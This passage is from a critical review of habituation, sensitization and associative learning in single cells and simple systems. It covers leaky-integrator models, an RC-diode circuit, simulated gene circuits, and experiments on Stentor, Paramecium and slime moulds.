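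Other hallmarks need smaller changes. Subliminal accumulation requires a threshold in the readout, y = max(0, u − x), so that x can keep rising after the response reaches zero. For dishabituation, a second stimulus makes x decay faster. For stimulus specificity, Smart and colleagues suggest using a separate unit for each kind of stimulus and taking the largest output as the overall response. They do not model habituation of dishabituation or long-term habituation.

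The basic model has only one input, so it cannot show specificity or dishabituation, either of which would rule out fatigue. The same two equations describe a muscle getting tired if x stands for a waste product that builds up when the muscle is stimulated and clears during rest.

### A resistor, a capacitor and a diode

The circuit that behaves like *Stentor* implements this model in hardware, with the threshold readout. The input voltage charges a capacitor through a resistor, and the capacitor drains through the same resistor between pulses. A second path connects the input to the capacitor through another resistor and a diode, and the output is the voltage across this second resistor. Current flows along this path only when the input exceeds the capacitor's voltage by about 0.66 volts. As the capacitor charges over repeated pulses, each new pulse exceeds its voltage by less, so the output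 falls.

Smart and colleagues simulated the circuit with a 470-ohm resistor and a 4,700-microfarad capacitor, giving the capacitor's voltage a time constant of about 2.2 seconds. They applied a 0.1-second pulse every second for 15 seconds. The output declined, and after a pause of about 15 seconds the next pulse produced the same response as the first. With other components, four pulses brought the output to zero, and it recovered almost fully about 14 seconds after the train ended. After a longer train, the same recovery took about 19 seconds, an effect called subliminal accumulation.

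The diode, the only nonlinear part, does very little. If a wire replaced it, the output would be roughly the input minus the capacitor's voltage. The peaks would still fall from pulse to pulse, but the output would swing below zero between pulses. The diode removes these negative values, which brings the circuit within the formal definition.

To produce dishabituation, Smart and colleagues add a switch that discharges the capacitor, so the next pulse has its full effect again. This meets the formal condition, but the second "stimulus" directly erases the memory through a switch added for that purpose.

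### The same arrangement in cell chemistry

In *Biochemically plausible models of habituation for single-cell learning*, Eckert, Vidal-Saez and colleagues (2024) simulated habituation in networks of reactions like those cells use for signalling. In these reactions, enzymes switch a protein between an active and an inactive form, for example by adding or removing a phosphate group. Each unit of the network has three such proteins, which serve as its input, memory and response. In an incoherent feedforward design, the input activates both the response and the memory, and the memory shuts the response down. In a negative feedback design, the response builds up the memory that suppresses it.

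Eckert and colleagues easily found settings at which a single unit's response declined and recovered, but found none that gave frequency sensitivity. They then chained two feedforward units into a network with 14 parameters and searched for good settings with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates found so far. They treated the response as level when successive peaks differed by less than 1 per cent, and as recovered when it came within 5 per cent of the first peak.

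In the best network, when stimuli came 15 time units apart, the response levelled off after 14 presentations and took 1,549 units to recover. When they came 25 units apart, it levelled off after 25 presentations and took 2,063 units to recover. Tripling the stimulus strength at the shorter interval raised the number of presentations needed from 14 to 40. The directions of these changes match the intensity hallmark and both parts of the frequency hallmark. One of the network's memories decayed about 26 times as fast as the other, and the slower one filled less under frequent stimulation, as in two leaky integrators in series. Three other networks, optimised separately, had the same two features.

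This network also explains why the frequency effect reversed when experimenters gave all their animals the same test after training. Immediately after training, the fast memory dominates, and the simulated response is weaker after frequent stimuli. Once the fast memory has cleared, the response is weaker after widely spaced stimuli, because these left more in the slow memory. Eckert and colleagues conclude that both accounts of the frequency effect are correct. This is true of their networks, but no one has yet shown that the animals work in the same way.

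They generously credit the networks with all seven single-stimulus hallmarks. They tested potentiation by starting the second series after half the recovery time, so the faster decline again came from leftover memory. They count long-term habituation as present for the same reason. In the test of subliminal accumulation, they stimulated the network until the change between peaks had fallen from 1 to 0.5 per cent, so the response was still declining slightly while the accumulation was supposed to be hidden.

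Rajan and Marshall (2024), in *Cellular cognition*, point out that the model does not show specificity, dishabituation or habituation of dishabituation. Its proteins are also abstract, and nobody has matched them to known pathways in a cell. They add that nobody had yet shown in single cells that the speed of recovery depends on the frequency of stimulation. They describe a rival model of *Stentor* in which touch receptors become inactive after use and the cell later makes new ones. If that model is right, some psychologists would call the result sensory adaptation, because the loss occurs in the receptor.

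### Perfect adaptation and habituation

Eckert and colleagues chose their two designs partly because both were already known to adapt to a constant stimulus. In control theory, a system shows perfect adaptation if its output returns to a set level under any constant input, as a well-heated house returns to 20 degrees whether it is cool or freezing outside. Many systems that adapt also habituate, but Smart and colleagues show that neither property implies the other. Adaptation is about the level where the output settles under a constant input, while habituation is about the successive peaks in response to a series of pulses.

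A network of three chemicals can adapt without habituating. It makes substance A at a constant rate k₁ and substance B at a rate k₂y, in proportion to the output y, and A and B destroy each other in pairs. The stimulus and A together drive the output. Since the pairs cancel, the difference between the amounts of A and B changes at the rate

k₁ − k₂y,

which is zero only when y = k₁/k₂. The output therefore settles at that level whatever the constant input. Smart and colleagues then gave the network pulses. When the reaction between A and B was slow, with a rate of 0.5, the peaks declined as the hallmark requires. At a rate of 16 they did not, although the network still adapted perfectly.

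Habituation does not imply perfect adaptation either, since the leaky integrator habituates without adapting perfectly. With N = 1 and α = β, a constant stimulus of strength 1 eventually brings x to 1 and the output to 0.5, where it stays. A stimulus of strength 2 brings x to 2 and the output to 0.67. The output never returns to zero, its level before the stimulus, and the level where it settles depends on the strength of the stimulus.

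To test for habituation as Smart and colleagues define it, an experimenter has to deliver the stimulus in pulses. The mealworm pupae lay under constant light, so the drop in their contractions does not show that they would respond less and less to a series of flashes.

### What follows from passing the core test

Suppose we know only that a sealed box's responses to a train of pulses declined and later recovered. If its output cannot go below zero and the box is not changing for some unrelated reason, it contains a fading trace of past pulses, and either the trace or its effect on the output is nonlinear. The decline and recovery do not show anything else about the box, such as whether it predicts anything, benefits from ignoring the pulses or distinguishes one kind of pulse from another.

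Eckert and colleagues regard sensitivity to frequency and intensity as the critical hallmarks. These are harder to obtain by accident, as they found in their search. But a box would need only a second, slower trace and a nonlinear input to pass those tests too.

Rajan and Marshall go much further when they write that the model illuminates how "complexity akin to consciousness emerges in single cells". The network's 14 parameters govern how readily six proteins switch between two forms. A simulation of those proteins can explain why a response falls and recovers, but it gives no reason to think the cell feels anything.

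A system that passes a habituation test may also contain more than habituation requires. Smart and colleagues describe an experiment in which Boon and colleagues exposed individual fruit flies to flashes of darkness and recorded whether each fly jumped at each of 1,050 chances. A three-parameter version of the leaky-integrator model captured much of the pattern in these records. Flies have brains and can do a great deal besides habituate, so the simplest model that fits a response curve is only a lower limit on what the system contains.

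## Sensitization, and how to tell it from conditioning

The sea slug *Aplysia* draws in its gill when something touches its siphon, the tube through which it expels water. After a shock to the tail, it withdraws the gill more strongly even at a light touch. If light touches then continue without further shocks, they gradually lose their effect. Pla-Mauri and Solé (2026), in *Engineering Basal Cognition*, cite this classic case because one reflex shows both sensitization and habituation. The slug need not have learned that touches go with shocks, since a shock alone strengthens its response to the next touch. Repeating a single, fairly strong stimulus can also strengthen the response to it.

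### Two processes behind one response

In 1970 Philip Groves and Richard Thompson, who had co-written the original list of hallmarks, proposed that habituation and sensitization occur at the same time. According to their dual-process theory, a stimulus weakens the pathway that leads from it to the response, and it also raises the animal's general responsiveness, including to other stimuli. The second effect is larger for strong stimuli and fades by itself. An observer sees only the sum of the two effects, so the response to a faint sound simply declines, while the response to a loud one may rise for the first few trials before habituation outweighs sensitization.

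The theory explains dishabituation differently. Suppose a tap makes an animal flinch by 10 mm, and after twenty taps habituation has reduced the flinch by 6 mm. A pinch then adds 5 mm to every response, and this boost halves each minute. The next tap produces a flinch of 10 − 6 + 5 = 9 mm. The response has returned, as the hallmark requires, but the pinch has not reversed any of the habituation. If habituation lasts for hours, a tap three minutes later produces a flinch of only about 4.6 mm, because the boost has mostly faded.

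If the pinch had erased the habituation instead, the flinch would have returned to 10 mm and stayed there until further taps reduced it. Pinching an animal that has never been tapped would also distinguish the two explanations, as the warm jet on fresh strips did for the gel.

### Why a rising response is weak evidence

In a linear system whose output cannot go below zero, successive peaks can only stay level or grow. Many very simple systems therefore show growing peaks when pulses arrive before the effect of the last one has died away. If the output is the leaky variable x itself, with one pulse a minute as before, the peaks are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and after a rest they start again from 1. But measured from the level just before each pulse, every response is exactly 1. Scoring the change rather than the peak avoids this false positive for sensitization.

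That correction would not rule out several other causes. A gel strip that contracts by 1.00 mm at first and by 1.30 mm after twenty pulses may have warmed up as current passed through it. The pulses may also have torn it, so that it resists less. A hand pump delivers more water once the first strokes have primed it, and a small fire grows by positive feedback as its heat dries the next piece of wood. Rising responses are common in simulations too. Samanta and colleagues found them in 30 per cent of the settings they tried in their model ecosystem, and found habituation in 3 per cent.

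A rise in the response is not enough to show sensitization. Strong stimulation should also increase the response to a different stimulus, so strong voltage pulses should make the gel contract further under the warm jet. The theory of a general boost predicts this spread, whereas in a test of habituation a drop in every response suggests fatigue. The increase should fade with rest, which would be evidence against tearing as the cause. Weak pulses on the same schedule should produce a smaller increase.

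A gel warmed by the pulses would also pass all three tests, because warmth could affect every contraction, fades with time, and increases with stronger pulses. The experimenter has to measure the temperature, or heat a fresh strip to the same temperature without any pulses. If that strip also contracts by 1.30 mm, warming explains the result without any need for sensitization.

### Sensitization by design

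Pla-Mauri and Solé took an engineering approach and asked how few genes a bacterium would need. They designed circuits from well-understood parts, with the gut bacterium *E. coli* in mind, and simulated them on a computer but did not build any in living cells.

Their habituation circuit has the same incoherent feedforward design as the network of Eckert and colleagues, but is built from genes. A signal molecule binds to a receptor protein, and together they switch on the genes for a fluorescent protein and a repressor. The fluorescent protein is the response, and the repressor blocks its production. The repressor is the memory because it breaks down a hundred times more slowly than the other proteins.

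For sensitization, the same repressor serves as the memory but acts on a different target. It blocks a second repressor, which otherwise holds down production of the receptor. Past signals therefore leave the cell with more receptors, and the next pulse has a larger effect. Let I be the amount of the first repressor, on a scale where 1 halves the activity of the gene it blocks, and let R be the level of the second. With the settings in the simulation, the receptor level X settles at

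X = 1 / (1 + R²), where R = 1.75 / (1 + I²).

X is 0.25 with no memory, 0.57 at I = 1 and 0.97 at I = 3. A pulse of strength 1 switches on the response gene to X²/(1 + X²) of its maximum, or about 6, 24 and 48 per cent respectively.

Pla-Mauri and Solé then restored one link from the habituation circuit, so that the first repressor also blocks the response gene, but only at higher concentrations. The response now rises and later falls. In their equations, it reaches about 3.3 times its initial size at I = 1.5, drops to 1.7 times at I = 3, and is below its initial size at I = 5. One slowly accumulating protein with two targets can therefore produce both of Groves and Thompson's processes without a second memory, even when all the stimuli are of the same kind.

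A third circuit shows the massed–spaced effect, in which the same total amount of training works better when spread out. The signal raises the level of an activator, which switches on the response gene and lingers after the signal has gone. In a simplified version, the gene is on whenever the activator exceeds 1, and the activator and the response protein decay at the same rate. A single dose of 4 keeps the gene on for two half-lives, and the response reaches 75 per cent of its possible maximum. If the dose is split into two doses of 2, one half-life apart, the first has fallen to 1 when the second raises the total to 3, so the gene stays on for about 2.6 half-lives and the response reaches 83 per cent. If the two doses are two half-lives apart, the gene switches off between them and the response reaches only 70 per cent.

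These circuits need a protein that outlasts the gap between stimuli. An *E. coli* cell in a poor medium divides about every two hours, which halves the concentration of any protein it has stopped making. Partly for this reason, Pla-Mauri and Solé suspect that natural bacteria use such circuits only in special conditions, if at all. *Stentor* takes two or three days to reproduce, so a slow memory has far more time to be useful.

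### How sensitization can pass for conditioning

In Pavlovian conditioning, the best-known form of associative learning, a weak or neutral stimulus comes just before a strong one, such as food or a shock, and after some pairings the subject responds to the weak stimulus alone. But strong stimuli also cause sensitization. A subject that has received ten shocks may react to almost anything, including a light it used to ignore. Psychologists call this pseudoconditioning.

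An early experiment on *Stentor* had this weakness. The cells received light and shock together and afterwards contracted when the light came on. As *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* notes, no group received the shocks alone, so nobody can tell whether the light's timing mattered.

The standard controls present the same stimuli in other arrangements and then test the weak stimulus alone.

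| Arrangement | Prediction if the subject is only sensitized | Prediction if it learns the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Weak just before strong | Response to weak rises | Response to weak rises |
| Unpaired: weak and strong well apart | Rises | No rise |
| Random: timing of each independent of the other | Rises | Little or no rise |
| Reversed order: strong just before weak | Rises | Little or no rise |
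| Two weak stimuli, only one paired with strong | Rises for both | Rises mainly for the paired one |

The unpaired arrangement is also flawed, because a subject that never receives the strong stimulus after the weak one could learn that the weak one means safety and respond less to it for that reason. In 1967 the psychologist Robert Rescorla recommended random timing to avoid this problem. Reversing the order keeps the two stimuli as close together as in training and changes only which comes first, so it is a good test of whether the subject has learned that the weak stimulus predicts the strong one. If anything, sensitization should be greatest in the reversed-order group, since the weak stimulus arrives right after the strong one.

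### Gelber's baited wire

The psychologist Beatrice Gelber trained *Paramecium* using bacteria, which the cells eat. In experiments she published in 1952, which Gershman and colleagues describe in detail, she repeatedly lowered a wire into the culture. On every third training trial, she coated the wire with bacteria and left it in for 15 seconds. After training, more cells clung to a clean wire than before, and more than in an untrained culture. In a second experiment, repeatedly dipping a clean wire did not have this effect.

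Neither experiment included a group that received bacteria without the wire, so feeding alone might have made the cells more likely to cling to any surface. Donald Jensen, another psychologist, raised a similar objection and showed that cells attached to the bottom of a slide more often when bacteria were present. Jensen also argued that the training had changed the culture rather than the cells, because bacteria left near the wire would attract *Paramecium* at the final test. Samples from near the wire did contain many bacteria.

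Gelber replied that stirring between trials should have dispersed the bacteria and that Jensen had used bacterial concentrations several orders of magnitude higher than hers. Katz and Deterline replicated the original effect in 1958, but found that it vanished if they stirred the culture vigorously after the last training trial. Gershman and colleagues suggest that stirring broke the predictive relation between wire and food, as happens when a rat starts to receive food at times unrelated to a signal. Leftover bacteria are a simpler explanation, since a single stir gives the cells little opportunity to learn that the relation has changed.

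The stirring result is not decisive either, because Katz and Deterline did not check how vigorous stirring affects the cells' behaviour in general. Gelber also found that the trained cells did not gather at the wire in the dark, which counts against Jensen because leftover bacteria should presumably attract them in the dark too. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”* suggests that the cells may have come to approach the wire's reflection or shadow.

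Gelber also found that cells still showed the effect three hours after spaced training but not after massed training. Gershman and colleagues point to the same pattern in bees and humans. This pattern is weak evidence of association, however, because the simulated gene circuit favours spaced signals even when it receives only one kind of stimulus.

Gershman and colleagues conclude that Gelber convincingly demonstrated Pavlovian conditioning, but these designs cannot support that conclusion. A better test would move trained cells into fresh fluid and put untrained cells into the fluid left over from training. If only the untrained cells cling to the wire, Jensen was right about the bacteria. If only the trained cells cling, a further group that receives food away from the wire could show whether pairing the wire with food mattered.

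### Vibration and shock in *Paramecium*

Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979) dealt with sensitization much more directly in *Classical conditioning in paramecia*. They held single cells in a short glass tube on top of a loudspeaker, with an electrode at each end. Each vibration lasted four seconds, and a shock during the last two made the cell jerk backwards and spin. They counted jerks and spins during the first two seconds, before the shock began. Untrained cells rarely reacted to the vibration.

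One experiment compared ten cells that received paired vibrations and shocks with ten that received the same number of each unpaired. A cell's score was positive if its responses became more frequent over the ten trials and near zero if they showed no trend. The paired cells averaged 0.70. The unpaired cells averaged −0.11 during the vibration and 0.11 in the two seconds before the shock, and neither average differed reliably from zero.

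The timing strengthens this comparison. Each vibration after the first began seven seconds after a shock had ended in the unpaired group, and sixteen seconds after in the paired group. If the shocks had only made the cells temporarily more responsive, the unpaired cells should have reacted more than the paired ones. Hennessey and colleagues had no dedicated reversed-order group, but this control serves part of the same purpose.

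They also tested whether the unpaired cells had learned that vibration meant safety. Another ten cells switched from unpaired to paired training and acquired the response, with an average score of 0.39, so if they had learned this, it did not prevent conditioning. In a further experiment with random timing, fifteen paired cells responded substantially more than fifteen controls. Twenty other cells received vibrations at two alternating frequencies, only one of which was paired with a shock. Their average score was 0.36 for the paired frequency and 0.005 for the unpaired one, even though the unpaired frequency always came on the trial after a shock.

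Fernando, Liekens and colleagues nevertheless argue in *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* (2009) that the study did not rule out pseudoconditioning or "associative sensitization". The objection about pseudoconditioning is hard to reconcile with these controls. Associative sensitization usually means that pairing strengthens a response the weak stimulus already produced, so this objection is weaker here because untrained cells hardly responded at all.

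The remaining doubts are about reliability. The groups were small, and the test of memory after 24 hours compared trained and untrained groups of only five cells each. Earlier attempts to condition *Paramecium* with shock or heat had given inconsistent results. A successful replication by an independent laboratory would now strengthen the evidence more than another control group would.

### Responses that have a direction

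A general increase in responsiveness can make an organism react more, but it does not by itself determine the direction of the reaction, so some experimenters have measured direction. In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings in a Y-shaped maze had learned to use a fan as a signal for light. For some plants the fan blew from the same arm as the light that followed, and for others from the opposite arm. When the fan later blew without the light, the seedlings' training influenced which arm they grew into. Simple sensitization to wind would not make one group grow towards the fan and the other away from it.

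The design was good, but Kasey Markel repeated the protocol in 2020 with more plants and a fully blinded analysis, and found no such effect. The two sides then argued over the replication in print. Replication can fail in animals with brains too. In *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, researchers paired weak ultraviolet light with shock in 18 worms, and responses to the light did not increase over five blocks of training.

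An experiment that rewards movement in only one direction can also make an unrelated change in movement look like learning. Over repeated trials, *Paramecium* and *Stentor* escape faster through the lower end of a narrow vertical tube, but Hinkle and Wood found in 1994 that *Stentor* swam downwards more often even when the exit was at the top.

*Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* describes another directional case. The researchers paired an electric field with a peptide that attracts *Amoeba proteus*, and the resulting pattern of movement persisted for 44 minutes on average. Here too, the key control is cells that receive the field and the peptide separately, because a cell might simply keep moving the way it last moved.

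### A weak tap before a strong one

In 2026 Doan, Theroux, Ramdas and Gershman released a preprint on associative learning in *Stentor*. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, they tested a few dozen cells in dishes. They followed a weak tap, which produced only modest contraction, with a strong tap one second later, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. After the first ten pairings the cells contracted at the weak tap, but this response weakened with further pairings. Gershman told Refractor that the result suggests individual cells can carry out "non-trivial learning algorithms".

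A rise followed by a fall would be expected if the cells learned that the weak tap predicts the strong one and later habituated to both. Dual-process theory predicts the same pattern without any learned link between the taps, and the combined gene circuit also produces it. Sensitization is a more serious alternative explanation here than in Hennessey's experiments. The two taps differ only in strength, and the weak one already made some cells contract, so a general increase in responsiveness could easily enlarge its effect. Refractor's account includes no results from control groups, and the curve alone is not enough to tell conditioning from sensitization.

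The usual controls need some care in *Stentor*, because a contracted cell takes about 45 seconds to extend again. In a reversed-order group, the weak tap would always reach a cell that had just contracted and could not visibly respond. Every group would therefore need occasional trials with the weak tap alone, given after the cells had fully extended.

Varying the delay between the weak tap and the strong one would avoid part of this difficulty. The strong tap could follow after one second in some groups and after ten or twenty in others, with 45 seconds always separating it from the next weak tap. All the cells would then have the same time to recover from a strong tap before the next weak one. Sensitization predicts a similar rise in every group, whereas conditioning predicts that the rise will depend on the delay.

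## Habituation in living things without neurons

### Jennings and the failed replication

Research on learning in *Stentor* began with the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings. In the early 1900s he let a stream of carmine, a powdered red dye, fall on *Stentor roeseli*, a colourless relative of the species in the tapping experiments. The cell first bent away. As the powder kept coming, the cell reversed the beat of its cilia (the tiny hairs that sweep food into its mouth), then contracted, and finally let go of its anchor and swam off. Jennings concluded that the cell had changed, because it responded differently to the same powder.

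According to *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, the physiologist Jacques Loeb had an influential rival theory that attributed the behaviour of single-celled organisms to tropisms. These are reactions to a force that acts unevenly on the body, as when a plant turns its leaves towards the light. A simple tropism depends only on the present stimulus, so it could not explain why the same powder produced four different reactions.

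In 1967 the psychologists Reynierse and Walsh tried to repeat Jennings's carmine experiment and did not find the sequence of reactions he had described. They had used a different species, *Stentor coeruleus*, which swims away more readily, but their result helped to discredit Jennings's work for half a century. In 2019 Joseph Dexter and colleagues obtained the original species, squirted it with tiny plastic beads and filmed the reactions Jennings had described, in roughly the same order. Dexter said in Lab Manager that the results should resolve the "long-standing confusion".

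The new experiment supports Jennings's observations, but the behavior is not habituation, because the cell reacts more drastically as the irritation continues. In Williams, *Single-Celled Organism Appears to Make Decisions*, Wallace Marshall, a cell biologist who did not co-write the study, says that a single cell can choose among several responses in a defined order. A simpler explanation, which also makes the response depend on the cell's history, is that irritation builds up inside the cell and each response has a higher threshold than the one before.

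### Why fatigue does not explain *Stentor*

The evidence for habituation comes from *S. coeruleus*, mostly from experiments that D. C. Wood began in the 1960s. Rajan, Makushok and colleagues review this work and add their own in *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (2023). Weak taps lose their effect faster than strong ones, which matches the intensity hallmark of habituation. Habituated cells still contract at a strong tap, and a series of strong taps produces no habituation. This counts against fatigue as the explanation, because strong taps should tire the cells soonest.

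Wood also found that habituation depended on the number and pattern of taps, not on how often the cell had contracted. Electrical recordings are consistent with this. A tap first produces a small voltage change at the cell's touch receptors, which sets off an action potential, the larger electrical spike that triggers contraction. During habituation the voltage change at the receptors shrinks considerably, while the spike hardly changes. The cell can therefore still contract, and the loss occurs close to the receptor.

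On a broad definition, that makes it sensory adaptation. But tapping one part of the cell's surface habituates the whole cell, so something must carry the effect across the cell, rather than each receptor just wearing out through its own use. In *Spirostomum*, another single-celled pond organism, habituation does not require a nucleus.

Individual cells also behave differently from the average. Among 22 cells that Rajan and colleagues followed one by one, 20 showed a single abrupt drop in how often they contracted, each at a different time. The smooth decline in the population came from averaging these steps. They describe each cell as having two states, responsive and unresponsive, with a fixed chance of switching between them at each tap. If p₁₂ is the chance of becoming unresponsive, p₂₁ the chance of switching back, and P₁ and P₂ the chances of contracting in each state, the population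 settles at a contraction rate of

(P₂p₁₂ + P₁p₂₁) / (p₁₂ + p₂₁).

For example, suppose responsive cells contract at 90 per cent of taps and unresponsive ones at 10 per cent. If 9 per cent of responsive cells switch off at each tap and 1 per cent of unresponsive cells switch back on, the average contraction rate across all cells settles at 18 per cent, even though no single cell contracts at an intermediate rate. The test for steps cannot completely rule out a gradual change within each cell, but the timing of the drops fits the two-state model better.

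### Weak and strong potentiation

A habituated *Stentor* usually loses its response faster in a second series of taps. This may be potentiation, or the cell may not have recovered from the first series. *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, a 2026 Harvard preprint published in eLife with reviewers' comments, tries to distinguish these explanations. An electromagnetic piston tapped a dish of cells 60 times, then 60 more times after a rest. The taps came one, two or three minutes apart and the rest lasted one, two, three or five hours, which made 12 conditions. The researchers tested 100 cells in each condition and scored each of the 144,000 responses as contraction or no contraction.

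They distinguish weak from strong potentiation. In the weak form, cells respond less to, say, the tenth tap of the second series than to the tenth tap of the first. The model with one leaky variable x reproduces this if x has not fully drained during the rest. In that model, though, a response of 0.89 is always followed by one of 0.64, in either series, because each response size corresponds to one value of x, which determines the next response.

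In strong potentiation, the response declines from the same level at a different rate in the second series than in the first. Suppose a slower variable z survives the rest and doubles the amount that each pulse adds to x. A response of 0.89 would then be followed by one of 0.48. The researchers call x a first-order memory, because the stimulus acts on it directly, and z a second-order memory, because it builds up through x.

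To look for the strong form, they fitted a smooth curve to each cell's responses and plotted how fast the probability of contracting fell against the probability itself. If a single variable controlled the response, both series of taps would follow the same line, and a partly recovered cell would start part of the way along it. The lines differed in all 12 conditions, and the difference shrank as the rest grew longer. With taps one minute apart and a one-hour rest, cells typically recovered about 70 per cent of their initial response. They then reached the halfway point of their decline in 36 per cent fewer taps than the first time, when it took about 11.

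One reviewer had long suspected that potentiation in *Stentor* was only incomplete recovery, but wrote that these plots clearly did not fit that idea. The reviewer also asked why the plot for two-minute intervals and a one-hour rest looked so odd. The researchers replied that the fitted curve for that condition starts to fall at once, whereas the others start flat. They also agreed to make their claims about how potentiation decays less definite.

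Their reply reveals a problem with the method. A curve that starts flat has an initial rate of decline of zero, so a second series that begins from partial recovery will depart from the first line near its beginning even if only one variable is at work. Counting the taps to the halfway point does not settle the question either, because if the decline begins slowly, a partly recovered cell may skip the slow stage.

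The argument for a second variable also assumes that the response reveals the state of the first, x. The preprint acknowledges that this assumption fails if the response stays flat while x changes. Suppose each tap adds 1 to x and the cell stops contracting when x reaches 10. If x falls to 4 during the rest, the cell contracts as readily as before but stops after six more taps. Its response has fully recovered and it shows potentiation, with only one variable. This is plausible at one-minute intervals, where single cells stop responding abruptly, but less likely at two and three minutes, where the fitted curves were more gradual.

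The recovery data are stronger evidence. An hour after training, cells had regained 70 per cent of their initial response if the taps had come one minute apart, 47 per cent if two minutes apart and 33 per cent if three. A model with a single leaky variable predicts the opposite order, because more frequent taps raise the variable further. Neither Wood nor Rajan and colleagues had examined how recovery depends on the frequency of the taps. Training time remains a confound, because sixty taps take three hours at three-minute intervals but one hour at one-minute intervals, so the cells that recovered most slowly had also trained for longest.

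The speed of the decline again depends on whether it is measured in taps or minutes. The number of taps cells took to reach the halfway point did not differ reliably across the three intervals (about 11, 12 and 13), but the corresponding times were about 11, 24 and 39 minutes.

The researchers also found that cells which habituated slowly in the first series sped up most in the second, and they take this as a sign that memory of the first series speeds up habituation in the second. Some of this pattern would arise by chance, since a cell that habituates unusually slowly in one series will tend to be closer to average in the next. They propose testing the idea more directly by interrupting a series, restoring the response to its starting level by some other means, and seeing whether the cell still habituates faster when the taps resume.

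### Blocking protein synthesis

In animals, drugs that stop cells from making proteins usually impair long-term memory. Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, gave two such drugs to *Stentor*, and the cells instead habituated faster and stayed habituated for longer. Marshall, the senior author, says in an article from UCSF that researchers had long thought forming a memory meant making a molecule and forgetting meant losing it.

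The result makes sense if taps inactivate touch receptors and the cell recovers by making new ones, as Rajan and Marshall had already proposed. A cell that cannot make new receptors would run out of working ones sooner and take longer to recover. The poison might also weaken contractions directly, so this interpretation depends on treated cells responding normally to a first tap and a strong tap.

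Rajan and colleagues also looked for the chemical change that inactivates the receptors. More calcium in the water improved habituation, while the drug KN-93 made it slower and shallower. KN-93 blocks CaMKII, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins when calcium rises and is also involved in learning in nerve cells. However, KN-93 also blocks some calcium channels, so the experiment does not isolate the enzyme's role. Most likely, a tap lets calcium in, the calcium activates the enzyme, and the enzyme modifies the receptors.

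After a habituated cell divides, its daughters can remain habituated. This could be because they inherit a share of its inactive receptors along with the rest of its membrane, though UCSF's article describes it as passing on "knowledge".

### Slime moulds on bitter bridges

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell, but according to Reid's *Thoughts from the forest floor* (2023), it contains millions of nuclei, can cover 900 square centimetres, and moves by pumping fluid through a network of tubes. A piece cut from it becomes a complete organism within minutes, so experimenters can easily produce many genetically identical subjects.

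Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, had slime moulds cross a 13-millimetre bridge of agar gel once a day to reach food. The bridge contained quinine for 140 of them and caffeine for 70, both of which slime moulds avoid. Another 200 crossed plain agar. On the first day, the plain group took about an hour to enter the bridge and another hour to cross it. The quinine group entered after two and a half hours and took four hours to cross, stretching out a thin arm. The caffeine group waited almost five hours but then crossed at normal speed.

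Over five days both delays shrank, and by the end the quinine group was crossing twice as fast as at the start. On the sixth day, moulds that met the other repellent for the first time reacted as strongly as untrained ones. All groups then crossed plain bridges for two days. When the repellents returned on the ninth day, the quinine group was as slow as on the first day, but the caffeine group's delay had only partly returned.

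Ordinary fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the response is a delay and fatigue should have lengthened it. The reaction to a new repellent does not rule out sensory adaptation, although Boisseau and colleagues write that it does. Quinine and caffeine may act on different receptors, and the researchers themselves suggest that the change happens "at the level of primary sensors". The long gap between crossings is better evidence against sensory adaptation, because a receptor would have most of a day to regain its sensitivity. Chemical tolerance is also possible. The mould might, for example, have started to break quinine down faster.

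The same laboratory then tested whether one slime mould could transfer its habituation to another. In *Direct transfer of learned behaviour via cell fusion in non-neural organisms*, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) trained moulds to cross salty bridges and let them fuse with untrained ones. They used more than 4,000 pieces of mould, according to Quanta Magazine's *Slime Molds Remember — but Do They Learn?*, and a fused mould behaved like a habituated one if at least one of its parts had been trained. In another test, they separated the moulds after one or three hours of fusion. The untrained moulds ignored the salt after three hours but not after one. Between those times a vein had formed between the two moulds, as shown in a photograph from CNRS, the French national research organisation. Whatever carries the habituation therefore seems to travel in the fluid inside the cell.

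### Is stored salt a memory?

Slime moulds that habituate to salt may store the memory in the salt they absorb. Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues (2019), in *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, fed slime moulds on salty oat gel for six days. The moulds then crossed a salty bridge about as readily as a plain one. They contained roughly ten times as much sodium as untrained moulds, and those with the most sodium hesitated least. The trained moulds lost most of this sodium during three days on ordinary food.

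Some moulds spent a month in a dried, dormant form. After revival, 94 out of 100 trained moulds crossed a salty bridge within a day, compared with 54 out of 98 untrained ones, and the trained moulds had kept some of their extra sodium. Boussard and colleagues also placed drops of salt water on untrained moulds for two hours. These moulds were as slow as others to begin exploring a salty dish, but then spread faster. Absorbed salt therefore reproduced part of the effect of training.

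The sodium counts as memory under the working definition because the input leaves it inside the mould, it remains after the input ends, and a later response depends on it. It is a leftover piece of the stimulus, but that is not a reason to exclude it, since the charge on the circuit's capacitor is also left over from the pulses.

Whether the moulds have learned anything is more doubtful. Salt draws less water out of a cell that is already salty, so the bridge may be a weaker stimulus for a trained mould, and the mould may be responding to it normally. A block of plain agar would show a similar pattern, taking up less salt at the next exposure after soaking in brine and more again after soaking in fresh water. The moulds also fed on salt continuously, so this experiment, like the one on mealworm pupae under constant light, does not track a response across separate stimuli.

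The salt may also have affected the moulds' general condition. When the researchers revived moulds after a year, about half of the trained ones survived, compared with 16 per cent of the others.

One further experiment would be to load untrained moulds with a different harmless solute at the same concentration. If they also cross the salty bridge quickly, the explanation is a general tolerance of concentrated solutions. Another would be to remove the sodium from trained moulds as fast as possible. If they hesitate again at once, the sodium was the whole memory, but if they still cross quickly, training left some other trace.

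Nobody has shown that slime moulds store quinine in this way, and the behaviour does not require it. Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*, reproduced the quinine results with a model in which the memory is a chemical of the mould's own. They divide the mould into a front and a rear, each with a pressure p that rises with the amount of this chemical. The mould advances at a speed of

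γ(p_rear − p_front),

where γ is a constant. Quinine makes the front produce more of the chemical, which raises the pressure there and slows the mould, but it also makes the front break the chemical down faster. Meanwhile some of it spreads to the rear.

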